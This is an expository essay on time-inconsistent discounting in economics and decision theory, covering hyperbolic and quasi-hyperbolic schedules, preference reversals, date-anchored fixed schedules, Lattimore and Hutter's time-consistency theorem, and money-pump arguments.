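# Fixing a discount schedule so that present and future selves agree

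## Discounting, and how a later self comes to disagree

Discounting means giving an outcome less importance the later it comes. Economists use it in cost-benefit analysis of public projects that cost money now and pay off over decades, and to describe how people save, borrow and put off unpleasant jobs. The standard model comes from a 1937 article in which Paul Samuelson treated a person's choices over time as an attempt to maximise one discounted sum. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a survey of the field, reports that Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. But the formula was simple, and economists adopted it almost at once.

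An agent that discounts the future may make a plan and later no longer want to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) concluded that a person who is free to reconsider will generally not stick to the plan that once looked best, even if every expectation behind it comes true. One proposed cure is to fix the discount for each calendar date once and for all.

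### Weights, rates and schedules

A discount weight is the number by which one multiplies the value of an outcome at a given time when comparing outcomes at different times. If an outcome is worth 100 units and its weight is 0.5, it counts for 50. The present, by convention, has weight 1. The whole list of weights, one for each time, is the discount schedule, and the value of a course of events is the sum of weight times value:

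V = w(0) × v(0) + w(1) × v(1) + w(2) × v(2) + …

Here v(n) is how good things are n years from now and w(n) is the weight at that delay.

The discount rate measures how fast the weights fall. For the year between delay n and delay n + 1 it is w(n)/w(n + 1) − 1, so a drop from 1 to 0.5 is a rate of 100 per cent, and a drop from 0.10 to 0.08 is a rate of 25 per cent. One can rebuild any schedule from its yearly rates. The rates can differ from year to year, and most of what follows depends on what happens when they do.

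The values in the sum are amounts of well-being, not money. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years may prefer 100 dollars now to 100 dollars then without discounting anything, because the money will do less for them once they are rich. Frederick and colleagues also distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later outcome (such as the chance that it never arrives), from time preference, which is a preference for having well-being sooner as such. The arithmetic is the same for both, but whether a given weight is justified depends a good deal on the reason for it.

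### Three common schedules

Exponential discounting uses one constant rate r, so w(n) = 1/(1 + r)^n. This is Samuelson's form, and it works like compound interest in reverse.

Hyperbolic discounting is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. Its usual formula is w(n) = 1/(1 + k × n), where k sets the degree of impatience. Psychologists derived such curves from experiments on animals, and people's answers often look similar. Frederick and colleagues describe a study by Richard Thaler in which people said how much money they would want later in place of 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20 dollars after a month, 50 after a year and 100 after ten years, equivalent to yearly rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent.

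Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also known as beta-delta discounting, is a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting. The present has weight 1, and a period n steps away has weight β × δ^n, with β below 1. The factor β reduces the weight of all later periods equally, and δ sets a constant discount rate between them. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised this form in 1968 to model altruism between generations. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied it to the saving decisions of a single consumer, and it has since become the usual choice in behavioural economics, mainly because it is easy to calculate with.

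The table gives some weights for each form. The quasi-hyperbolic column uses the values that Laibson plots, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99.

| Delay in years | Exponential, r = 10% | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.333 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.386 | 0.091 | 0.543 |
| 11 | 0.350 | 0.083 | 0.537 |
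| 20 | 0.149 | 0.048 | 0.491 |
| 50 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.363 |

With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights at first fall much faster than the exponential ones, but at fifty years the hyperbolic weight is larger. Any hyperbola eventually ends up above any exponential curve because the hyperbola's yearly rate keeps shrinking. With k = 1, that rate is 100 per cent for the first year of delay, 50 per cent for the second and about 9 per cent for the eleventh. The quasi-hyperbolic rate drops once, from 68 per cent in the first year to about 1 per cent in every year after.

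### The choice between 100 and 150

Suppose an agent uses the hyperbolic schedule with k = 1, so it weights well-being by 1/(1 + delay in years). It can have 100 units of well-being in year 10 or 150 units in year 11, and it knows both the amounts and the dates for certain.

In year 0 the delays are 10 and 11 years. The 100 units count for 100/11, or 9.1, and the 150 units for 150/12, or 12.5, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger outcome.

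In year 10 the delays are 0 and 1, so the 100 units count for 100 and the 150 units count for 150/2, or 75. The agent now prefers to take the 100 units at once.

The later outcome keeps its lead until year 9. In year 5 it is worth 21.4 and the earlier outcome 16.7, and in year 8 the values are 37.5 and 33.3. In year 9 both are worth exactly 50, and after that the earlier outcome is worth more.

The later self disagrees because the discount rate for a given year depends on how far away that year is. Waiting from year 10 to year 11 raises the agent's well-being by half, so the wait is worth it whenever the discount rate for that year is below 50 per cent. At year 0, that year is the eleventh year of delay and its rate is 9 per cent, so the agent prefers to wait. By year 10, it is the first year of delay and its rate is 100 per cent, so the agent no longer wants to wait.

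The quasi-hyperbolic agent also reverses its preference. In year 0 it values the earlier outcome at 54.3 and the later one at 80.6, but in year 10 it values them at 100 and 89.1. An exponential agent with a discount rate of 10 per cent does not reverse its preference. It values the outcomes at 38.6 and 52.6 in year 0 and at 100 and 136.4 in year 10, so the later outcome is worth 36 per cent more in both years.

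If an agent counts delays from the present, its ranking of two outcomes a year apart depends on the ratio between neighbouring weights, w(n + 1)/w(n), where n is the number of years until the earlier outcome. Since n shrinks as the outcomes approach, the ratio must be the same at every n for the agent never to change its mind, whatever the two amounts. A schedule with a constant ratio is exponential. Strotz proved that, for whole plans of consumption and schedules that depend only on delay, later decisions confirm earlier ones if and only if the discount rate is constant. He called this "the harmony case" and saw no reason why anybody should happen to have such a schedule.

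### Who disagrees with whom

The agent of year 0 and the agent of year 10 can be described as two parties to a dispute, and much of the literature calls them "selves". Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Laibson models a consumer with a given number of periods to live as a game with that many players, each of whom controls spending for one period. The economist Thomas Schelling used "selves" a little differently, to describe a smoker who seems to be two people, one who wants a long life and another who loves tobacco.

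Feigenbaum (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, finds the "multiplicity of selves" off-putting, because with many selves it seems arbitrary whose preferences to use in judging how well the person's life is going. That is a fair complaint, and using the word "selves" does not resolve it.

Here a self is the agent at one moment, with the preferences it has then. The agent's self in year 10 can be regarded as the same person at a later time, as when people speak of their younger selves, or as a different person. The arithmetic is the same either way, because it depends only on how the agent ranks the same two dated outcomes in year 0 and in year 10. An agent is time-consistent if the two rankings match for every such pair of outcomes. The agent in the example is time-inconsistent because its rankings don't always match.

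### Reversal, learning and impatience

People change their minds for many reasons, and most of these have nothing to do with the shape of a discount schedule.

People who reverse a choice have often learned something. A 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski found that many women who had opposed anaesthesia in childbirth changed their minds once labour became painful, and later writers widely cited this as a case of hyperbolic discounting. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) point out in *Four days later in Cincinnati* that almost all the reversals came from first-time mothers, a detail those writers seldom discuss. These women might well have underestimated the pain, while women who had given birth before mostly kept to their first choice. Learning explains this pattern, which discounting alone does not. In the choice between 100 and 150, by contrast, the agent knows everything relevant from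 the start.

People may also reverse a choice because their tastes have changed. Read and colleagues imagine someone who keeps booking a table at a Thai restaurant and then goes to eat Greek food. Attributing this to hyperbolic discounting would require some evidence that Greek food gives its pleasure sooner and Thai food gives more of it overall. A change in impatience is also a change of taste. Suppose an agent discounts at a constant 10 per cent in year 0 and at a constant 60 per cent in year 10. In year 0 it prefers 150 in year 11 to 100 in year 10 (52.6 against 38.6), but in year 10 it prefers the 100 (100 against 93.8), even though its schedule is exponential both times. Frederick and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind to the claim that constant rates guarantee consistency. The hyperbolic agent's reversal is stranger, because its schedule gives each delay the same weight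 in year 10 as it did in year 0, and only the time has changed. Strotz describes the later schedule as the old one "shifted forward in time".

Impatience alone does not produce a reversal either. An exponential agent with a steady discount rate of 60 per cent is very impatient. In year 0 it values the two outcomes at 0.91 and 0.85, and in year 10 at 100 and 93.8, so it prefers the 100 throughout. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, adds that a reversal can also run the other way. Someone who enjoys looking forward to things might always care little about the current year and a lot about later ones. Such a person would plan a feast for 2015 and then put it off when 2015 came.

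How often people reverse their choices because of discounting is less settled than the popularity of the idea suggests. In the textbook pattern, someone prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews a long series of experiments in which both pigeons and people shift towards the smaller, earlier reward as it comes closer. But in most of the human experiments, people make both choices on the same day, so their answers do not show that they will switch a month later. Read and colleagues describe a boy who wants to buy a present for his girlfriend's birthday in three weeks. He prefers 100 dollars now to 110 in four weeks, and 110 in thirty weeks to 100 in twenty-six. This looks like hyperbolic discounting, but he need never change his mind, because he chooses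 the earlier money only to have it in time for the birthday.

Fewer studies return to the same people, and their results conflict. Patients in a substance abuse programme mostly shifted towards the earlier money in one study, while business students mostly shifted away from it in another. Read and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants had every reason to think their choices were binding, and found shifts in both directions equally common. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, found that at least half of his subjects were time-consistent. About half of the rest had stationary preferences, meaning that at any one time their ranking of two rewards stayed the same when both were moved in time by an equal amount. A hyperbolic schedule does not allow stationary preferences, so these subjects changed their minds for some other reason.

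The example still holds, regardless of how many people discount this way. An agent that has hyperbolic weights and always measures delays from the present moment will reverse its preference.

### The moving present

It is worth writing the discounted sum once more, with the present moment made explicit. Let s be the year in which the agent evaluates and t the year in which an outcome falls. Then

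V at s = the sum, over all years t, of w(t − s) × v(t).

The values v(t) are fixed to dates, so only s changes as time passes, and it enters only through the delay t − s. Such a schedule is delay-based, meaning that it always starts from the agent's present.

Strotz saw that a person can also weight a future pleasure by its calendar date rather than by its distance from the present. He might give special weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because that day is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. If the weight depends on distance, it will probably grow as the day approaches, whereas a weight that depends only on the date will not change. Strotz remarks that people commonly overlook this distinction because it has no consequences in a theory that takes the present as fixed.

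Rasmusen makes the same distinction the centre of his paper. Planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter, he might discount at 10 per cent a year up to 2015 and at 5 per cent for the ten years after that, because he expects her to grow more patient. The rate varies, and yet he will be as happy with the plan in 2014 as he was in 2008. Trouble would start only if he applied the 10 per cent every year afresh to whichever seven years came next. (He calls any schedule tied to dates "exponential", even one with a varying rate; Laibson, like most economists, keeps the word for a constant rate.)

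So this kind of reversal requires both a discount rate that varies with delay and delays that are measured afresh from each new present. Strotz's harmony case removes the first condition. But an agent might have reasons to keep its uneven weights, in which case it has to remove the second. In the choice between 100 and 150, the dates stay fixed at years 10 and 11, but the delays shrink from 10 and 11 years to 0 and 1, and the weights change with them.

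## Weights tied to dates, and the proof that later selves then agree

An agent can keep an uneven schedule and still avoid reversals if it stops measuring delays from the present. The proposal is that it choose one function from dates to weights, and that every one of its selves use that function. Call the function G. In year s the agent then values what lies ahead as

V at s = the sum, over all years t from s onward, of G(t) × v(t).

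A schedule of this kind is a fixed schedule. None of its weights depends on the year of evaluation. That year appears in the formula only to mark where the sum starts, since the agent cannot change past years.

The easiest way to make a fixed schedule is to take a delay-based one and count its delays from a single date for good. That date is the anchor date. A hyperbola anchored in year A has G(t) = 1/(1 + k × (t − A)), which is the usual formula with A where the present used to be. (The formula breaks down before the anchor. With k = 1, the year just before it would have an infinite weight, so an agent that already exists by then needs some other weights for those years.)

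The idea has come up at least twice on the forum LessWrong. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Against Discount Rates*, a commenter imagined an agent that gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to benefits up to a hundred years off and no weight to anything later. If such an agent could rewrite itself, the commenter argued, it would want to fix the variable t in its schedule at the time of the rewriting. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) made the same prediction about an agent that discounts hyperbolically. Both describe what the self doing the rewriting would want, without arguing that later selves ought to go along with it.

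### The choice between 100 and 150 with a stopped clock

If the hyperbola with k = 1 is anchored in year 0, year 10 has weight 1/11 and year 11 has weight 1/12. The agent again chooses between 100 units in year 10 and 150 units in year 11. In year 0 these outcomes count for 9.1 and 12.5, so the agent plans to wait. The anchoring makes no difference at this point, because the present is year 0. In year 10 the weights are unchanged, so the agent still prefers to wait.

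| Year of evaluation | 100 and 150, delays from the present | 100 and 150, delays from year 0 | Delays from year 0, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 and 12.5 | 9.1 and 12.5 | 9.1 and 12.5 |
| 5 | 16.7 and 21.4 | 9.1 and 12.5 | 54.5 and 75.0 |
| 9 | 50.0 and 50.0 | 9.1 and 12.5 | 90.9 and 125.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 and 75.0 | 9.1 and 12.5 | 100.0 and 137.5 |

The last column divides each value by the weight of the current year, so that the present again has weight 1. Both values grow by the same factor as the outcomes approach, so the later outcome is worth 37.5 per cent more in every row.

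When time is counted from a fixed anchor date, the year between the two outcomes is always the eleventh, so its discount rate stays at 9 per cent instead of rising to 100 per cent.

A fixed schedule makes the selves agree, but the anchor determines whose original preference they agree on. If the agent had anchored the hyperbola in year 10, the two years would have weights 1 and 1/2, and every self using those weights, including the self in year 0, would want the 100 units.

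### Dates, delays and the shape of the curve

Nothing in the example depends on the curve being a hyperbola. Rasmusen makes the stronger claim that the curve's shape doesn't matter, and he supports it with a schedule that follows a shallow hyperbola (k = 0.1) but attaches its weights to dates. The first two rows below are his, and the other two follow from them.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
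| Weight, evaluated in year 0 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Rate for the year ending then, evaluated in year 0 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Same rate, evaluated in year 3, weights tied to dates | – | – | – | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Same rate, evaluated in year 3, weights tied to delays | – | – | – | 10% | 9% | 8% |

An agent's full discount curve in year 0 is not enough to tell whether it will keep its plans, because the curve is the same whether the weights are tied to dates or to delays. An observer would have to check again in year 3 whether the rate for year 4 is still 8 per cent or has risen to 10. The second check is unnecessary only for an agent with a constant rate, since dates and delays then give the same answer.

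Rasmusen compares discount rates with interest rates on bonds. Everyone in finance knows that long-term and short-term interest rates differ, but most theoretical models use a single rate for convenience. He thinks a constant personal discount rate is also just a convenience if the person discounts by date, but a substantive assumption if the person discounts by delay, because without it later selves would want to change earlier plans. Rates tied to dates can also rise over time. He suggests he might use 3 per cent for himself now and 15 per cent for 2058, when he expects to be in his "second childhood" and barely aware of future consumption.

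The shape of the discount schedule still matters if the schedule restarts at each new present, because an exponential agent stays consistent even then. The proposal relies on Rasmusen's argument that tying the weights to dates is enough to make present and future selves agree, whatever the schedule's shape.

Rasmusen calls every date-based schedule "exponential", which explains the puzzling title of his table, "Exponential Discounting with a Hyperbolic Shape". Drouhin (2009), in *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent*, makes a similar point in the opposite terms, giving examples of hyperbolic discount functions that are time-consistent. He presents them as a challenge to the common belief, dating back to Strotz, that only exponential discounting can be time-consistent. The examples don't contradict Strotz's theorem itself, which covers only schedules that depend on delay.

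Governments often commit themselves to what Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, calls a "fixed schedule of discount rates". The British government, for example, uses 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5 per cent beyond that. Despite the name, this schedule is based on delays, which officials measure afresh at every decision, so it can produce a small reversal. Suppose a project could yield benefits worth 100 in 2059 or 103.2 in 2060. In 2026 both delays fall in the 3 per cent band, and the later benefit is worth slightly more because waiting a year adds 3.2 per cent. In 2036 both delays fall in the 3.5 per cent band, and the earlier benefit is worth more.

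### A test for any schedule

There is a short test that separates the schedules that produce reversals from those that do not. Let F(a, b) be the weight that the agent in year a puts on an outcome in year b, with F(a, a) = 1 and all weights above zero. In year a, the agent compares a later year c with an earlier year b by the ratio F(a, c)/F(a, b). When year b arrives, it compares them by F(b, c), since year b now has weight 1. The two selves agree about b and c exactly when these ratios are equal, which is to say when

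F(a, b) × F(b, c) = F(a, c).

Discounting from c back to b and then from b back to a must give the same result as discounting from c to a in one step. The hyperbola with a moving clock fails this test. Its weight is 1/11 from year 0 to year 10 and 1/2 from year 10 to year 11, which multiply to 1/22, but its weight from year 0 directly to year 11 is 1/12.

A fixed schedule always passes. If the agent rescales G so that the present has weight 1, then F(b, c) = G(c)/G(b), and

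G(b)/G(a) × G(c)/G(b) = G(c)/G(a),

because G(b) cancels. With the anchored hyperbola, the weight from year 10 to year 11 is 11/12 instead of 1/2, and 1/11 × 11/12 is indeed 1/12.

The converse holds too. Suppose that some schedule passes the test for all dates, and define G(t) as F(0, t), the weight that the first self gives to year t. Setting a = 0 in the condition gives G(b) × F(b, c) = G(c), and so F(b, c) = G(c)/G(b). Every later self's weights therefore come from the first self's list. There was nothing special about year 0 here. Starting from year 5 would give the same function for later years, divided throughout by G(5). (If F also has to depend on the delay alone, only exponential schedules are left.)

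Chances of survival satisfy this condition. The chance that a 20-year-old will live to 80 is the chance of living to 50 times the chance that a 50-year-old will live to 80. Feigenbaum observes that if a person discounts at a constant rate and also allows for the risk of dying, the combined schedule is generally not exponential, because the risk of dying varies with age. It is still time-consistent. When someone reaches 50, their estimated chance of reaching 80 rises, but their chances of reaching 81 and 82 rise by the same factor, so later years keep the same weights relative to one another.

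### Lattimore and Hutter's theorem

The test compares single outcomes on known dates, but an agent usually has many decisions to make, with some chance involved and much to learn along the way. The computer scientists Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked in *Time Consistent Discounting* which schedules keep an agent from changing its mind in that setting. A revised version, *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), proves the main result in a different way.

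In their model, at each time step the agent takes an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and makes an observation. An environment specifies how likely each observation is, and what reward follows, given everything that has happened so far. A policy assigns an action to every possible history.

The unusual feature is that the self at each time k has its own list of weights. Write d(k, t) for the weight that this self gives to time t. It ranks policies by the expected value of

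d(k, k) × r(k) + d(k, k + 1) × r(k + 1) + d(k, k + 2) × r(k + 2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at time t. The model does not require the lists of different selves to have anything to do with one another. In the case that Strotz studied, all of them are a single list that moves along with the agent. A person who plans a few months ahead as a child and thinks about retirement as an adult has flatter lists later in life. With a fixed schedule, all the lists are the same.

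Lattimore and Hutter call such a collection of lists time-consistent if, in every environment, all the selves have the same best policies for the time ahead of them. Their theorem is that this happens if and only if each self's list is a positive multiple of the first self's list from that self's own time onward. With year 0 as the first time, the condition is that for every k there is a number α(k) above zero such that

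d(k, t) = α(k) × d(0, t) for every t from k onward.

The table compares three possible lists for the self in year 2 with the first self's list, which follows the hyperbola with k = 1.

| List | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Multiple of the first list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | – |
| Year 2, fixed schedule | – | – | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 throughout |
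| Year 2, fixed schedule, rescaled | – | – | 1 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 3 throughout |
| Year 2, delays from the present | – | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3, then 2, then 5/3 |

The theorem has one restriction that affects hyperbolic weights. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an agent with such weights and an endless life may have no best policy. When the weights have no finite sum, Lattimore and Hutter consider only environments in which the rewards still to come eventually dwindle to nothing.

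### The proof

For the easy half of the proof, suppose that the list of weights for the self at time k is α(k) times the first self's list. The later self then values every policy at α(k) times the value it would have under the first self's weights. Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the same policies are best under both lists. Rewards from before time k don't affect this order because the agent can no longer change them. The result also holds when rewards are uncertain, because expected values scale by the same factor.

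This half is close to trivial, since selves who all add up the same numbers reach the same ranking. The other half is more interesting because it rules out every alternative.

Suppose the list of the self at time k is not a positive multiple of the first list. This can happen in two ways.

In one case, some date has a positive weight in one self's list and a weight of zero in the other's. If the agent can choose between a reward of 1 on that date and nothing, the self with the positive weight strictly prefers the reward, while the other is indifferent. Their best policies therefore differ.

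Otherwise, the two lists have zeros in the same places, but the multiple changes from one date to another. Then there are two dates, t1 and a later t2, for which the ratio d(0, t2)/d(0, t1) differs from the ratio d(k, t2)/d(k, t1). Choose a number r halfway between the two ratios, and build an environment with a single fork in it. One branch pays r at t1, the other pays 1 at t2, and nothing else ever pays anything. A self prefers the early reward when

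r × (weight of t1) > 1 × (weight of t2),

or, dividing by the weight of t1, when r is larger than its own ratio. Since r lies above one ratio and below the other, one self wants the early reward and the other wants the late one. So any mismatch between the lists leads to disagreement in at least one environment, and that completes the proof. (If r comes out above 1, one can shrink both rewards by the same factor to keep them within the model's limits. The 2013 paper also swaps the two preferences in its last line, a slip that does no damage.)

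The choice between 100 in year 10 and 150 in year 11 is of this kind. Under the delay-based hyperbola, the ratio of year 11's weight to year 10's is 11/12 in year 0 and 1/2 in year 10. The early amount is 2/3 of the late one, which lies between those ratios. The agent's preference reverses for any pair in which the early amount is more than 1/2 and less than 11/12 of the late one. An agent offered 40 early or 100 late would wait both times, and one offered 95 early or 100 late would take the 95 both times.

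The proof in the 2011 paper uses a point of indifference instead. It takes two rewards between which the first self is indifferent. Under the anchored hyperbola, for example, 11 units in year 10 and 12 units in year 11 are each worth 1 to that self. If the later self never disagrees, it must also be indifferent, so its two weights must have the same ratio as the first self's. A self in year 10 that counts delays from its own present would value these rewards at 11 and 6, and so would prefer the first.

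### What the theorem includes and excludes

Lattimore and Hutter conclude that all time-consistent lists arise from a single list, up to scaling. So within their model, any agent whose selves agree in every environment ranks its options as though it had a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

That includes the ordinary exponential agent. At a rate of 10 per cent, the self in year 0 gives years 10 and 11 the weights 0.386 and 0.350, and the self in year 10 gives them 1 and 0.909. The second pair is 2.59 times the first (1.1 to the tenth power). The agent makes the same choices whether it counts delays from the present or follows a fixed schedule.

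But it does not include every agent whose selves all discount exponentially. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) describes an agent that at first multiplies by 0.95 for each step of delay, then uses 0.75 instead one step later in its life.

In the paper's example, 100 units are available at one step and 110 at the next. Relative to the 100, the first self values the later reward at 0.95 × 110, or 104.5, and wants to wait. The second self values it at 82.5 and does not want to wait. Both selves' lists of weights have the smooth shape that textbooks recommend, but neither list is a multiple of the other. Two copies of the same anchored hyperbola would satisfy the theorem's condition.

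Drouhin (2020), in *Non-stationary additive utility and time consistency*, proves a counterpart of this result for a person who consumes and saves in continuous time. Time consistency then holds if and only if the function inside the sum splits into two factors, one that depends only on the date of decision and one that depends only on the date of consumption. The first factor corresponds to α(k), and the second contains the fixed weights. In terms of rates, Drouhin's condition is that the discount rate for a given date must not depend on when the person decides.

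Selves with mismatched lists can still agree in many environments, though not in every one. Feigenbaum studies a household that only has to decide how fast to spend its money, and that keeps making new plans with delay-based weights. He proves that if interest rates are constant and the household's utility function belongs to a standard family, its spending is identical to that of another household with a fixed schedule. The second household's schedule is not simply the first one's curve with an anchor. For example, a household that looks only a few years ahead has a counterpart whose weights fall steeply for most of its life and more gently near the end. Telling such households apart requires offering them choices that lie wholly in the future, such as one cookie tomorrow or two the day after, and Feigenbaum thinks these rarely come up outside experiments.

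He infers that the debate over which kind of schedule people have is "academic". Perhaps it is for predicting how much a household will spend. But identical spending does not show that the selves agree, because the first household goes on making plans that it does not keep, while the second keeps its plans.

### What the selves agree about

Present and future selves agree on how to rank the options that still lie ahead, and that ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. In year 10, a self that uses the anchored hyperbola gives its own present a weight of 1/11. Multiplying all its weights by 11 turns them into 1, 11/12, 11/13 and so on, and leaves its choices unchanged. The weight of 1/11 therefore doesn't mean that the self hardly cares about its present, since its weights on later years are low too.

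The theorem allows any positive multiple of a self's weights, so the numbers of different selves have no common unit unless someone supplies one. If the self in year 10 has a value of 9.1 and a self with rescaled weights has a value of 100, it doesn't follow that the second cares eleven times as much.

The agreement does not cover the past. Lattimore and Hutter note that the weight a self gives to earlier times never affects their results, since no action can change the rewards of those times. Rasmusen allows that a person who discounts by date may regret in 2009 having spent so much in 2008. The person is still time-consistent, because the money is already spent and the plan for the remaining years does not change.

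The selves also have to share the values v(t). If a person's tastes in food change, their selves can disagree about what to eat even under a fixed schedule. There is no sharp line between weights and values once both depend only on dates. Strotz put the importance of a birthday into the utility function rather than the discount function. One could do the same with a whole fixed schedule, by counting an outcome in year 10 as worth 1/11 as much to begin with and then not discounting at all. Lattimore and Hutter mention a similar suggestion from earlier work by Legg and Hutter, who thought an explicit discount was unnecessary because the environment's rewards could reflect a preference for early or late ones.

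### Fixing the weights and fixing a plan

An agent with fixed weights can still change its actions when it learns something new. Suppose the agent with the anchored hyperbola has decided to wait for the 150 units, but learns in year 9 that they have only a one in two chance of arriving. Their expected amount is now 75, which has a weighted value of 75/12, or 6.25. The certain 100 has a weighted value of 9.1, so the agent takes it instead.

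Its self in year 0 has no reason to object, because it would have done the same calculation with the same weights if asked in advance what to do should the chance fall to one half. Both selves would wait for the 150 if the chance were above 8/11, or about 73 per cent, and take the 100 if it were below. The self that counts delays from the present would take the 100 in year 10 even if the 150 were certain, so it changes its mind even without news.

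This is why Lattimore and Hutter define agreement over policies, which map each possible history to an action. A time-consistent agent may do something in year 10 that it thought very unlikely in year 0. But if it reaches a situation it had foreseen, with the information it had expected to have there, it will not reject the action it had judged best for that situation.

A fixed plan is much cruder than fixed weights. An agent that had bound itself in year 0 to take the later outcome would keep waiting after the bad news in year 9, and its year-0 self would regret that as much as anyone. Strotz wrote that it is not rational to keep to a plan merely because it was optimal at an earlier date. An agent with fixed weights never has to. It can work out a new plan from scratch every year, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that the first self loses nothing by this, because acting on each self's best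 policy in turn yields the same value as following the first self's best policy throughout.

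## Whether reason requires the selves to agree

Tying weights to dates makes the selves agree, but it also makes the anchored agent pass up 100 units in year 10 that it could have had immediately. A self with delay-based weights would think that a bad choice. Accepting this drawback makes sense only if there was something wrong with the disagreement. Different people can want different things without anyone being irrational, so it isn't obvious that the selves of one agent have to agree.

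The best-known argument that reason requires an agent's present and future selves to agree is that, if they disagree, someone can offer the agent a series of trades that are each acceptable but together produce a pure loss. Philosophers call such a series a money pump.

### Two swaps and two fees

Suppose the agent with delay-based hyperbolic weights (k = 1) is due to receive 100 units in year 10. In year 0, a dealer offers to replace them with 150 units in year 11, for an immediate fee of 1 unit. The agent values the 100 at 9.1 and the 150 at 12.5, so it accepts. In year 10, the dealer offers to replace the 150 units due in year 11 with 100 units now, again for a fee of 1 unit. The agent now values the 150 at only 75 and would pay up to 25 units to swap back, so it accepts again.

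It ends with the 100 units it started with, less a fee in year 0 and another in year 10. The fees leave it worse off in those two years, and it is no better off in any other year.

An agent with the same hyperbola anchored in year 0 also accepts the dealer's offer in year 0. But in year 10 it still prefers the 150, so it refuses to swap back, even without a fee. The dealer would have to add more than 37.5 units to persuade it. It ends with 150 units in year 11, as it planned, having paid only one fee.

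No finite series of trades can pump an agent whose fixed schedule gives every date a positive weight. Such an agent uses the same weights every time and accepts a trade only if the trade does not lower the weighted sum of values across dates. A pump would have to lower that sum, because it would leave the agent worse off at some dates and better off at none.

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of the philosophical debate, sets out the argument in its usual form, as a case for discounting at a constant rate. Applied only to agreement between selves, it runs:

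1. If an agent's selves give different relative weights to two future dates, there is a series of trades, each acceptable to the self that makes it, that leaves the agent worse off at some dates and better off at none.
2. An agent open to such a series of trades is irrational.
3. So an agent is irrational if its selves give different relative weights to two future dates.

### An agent that sees the trades coming

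An agent that knows itself well would not pay the dealer in year 0, because it can work out that it will swap back in year 10 and that the fee would buy it nothing. It therefore keeps its 100 units.

Foresight saves the fees but leaves the disagreement as large as before. The self in year 0 still wants the 150 units, and the swap is worth 2.4 to it even after the fee, but it has to decline because of what it would do later.

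Foresight also fails when the later offer stands whatever the agent did earlier. It worked before because the offer to swap back was open only to an agent that had already swapped. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes a pair of trades with an unconditional later offer, and one can build such a pair for the hyperbolic agent. Suppose the agent is due to receive 100 units in year 10 and another 100 in year 11. In year 0 it can give up 60 of the year-10 units for 70 more in year 11. In year 10 it can give up 90 of the year-11 units for 50 more at once.

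| Trades accepted | Units in year 10 | Units in year 11 | Value in year 0 | Value in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 17.4 | 150 |
| Year 0 only | 40 | 170 | 17.8 | 125 |
| Year 10 only | 150 | 10 | 14.5 | 155 |
| Both | 90 | 80 | 14.8 | 130 |

In year 10 the agent accepts the offer whatever it did before, since 155 is more than 150 and 130 is more than 125. Its year-0 self can foresee this, so it can choose only between the last two rows. That self accepts too, because 14.8 is more than 14.5. The agent ends with 10 fewer units in year 10 and 20 fewer in year 11 than if it had never traded, and both selves would have preferred no trades. Ahmed calls this kind of loss "unavertable even if foreseen". The anchored agent accepts in year 0, refuses in year 10 and gets 40 and 170, which both its selves rank highest.

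These trades involve no fees, and a dealer can use the same method against any two selves whose relative weights differ. The agent values a year-11 unit at 0.92 of a year-10 unit in year 0, but at only 0.5 in year 10. The dealer picks two exchange rates between those figures (here 0.86 and 0.56), sells year-11 units to the agent at the higher rate in year 0, and buys them back at the lower rate in year 10. So the premise that disagreement makes an agent exploitable is true, at least for agents that judge each trade by their preferences at the time.

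This money pump requires less foresight from the agent than some others do. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) discuss agents with cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) who reason backwards from their last choice. They object that such an agent has to trust that it will be rational later, even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. In this pump, the self in year 0 only has to know that in year 10 it will prefer 50 units at once to 90 a year later.

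### Whether a sure loss shows irrational preferences

The money pump is supposed to be a problem because its result is worse by the standards of every self involved. The agent's lower total well-being can't be the whole problem, because discounting alone can cause that. When the delay-based agent takes 100 units in year 10 instead of 150 in year 11, it loses 50 units without any dealer's help, and an exponential agent with a high enough discount rate does the same. As Podgorski points out, anyone who objects to that loss can object to discounting directly.

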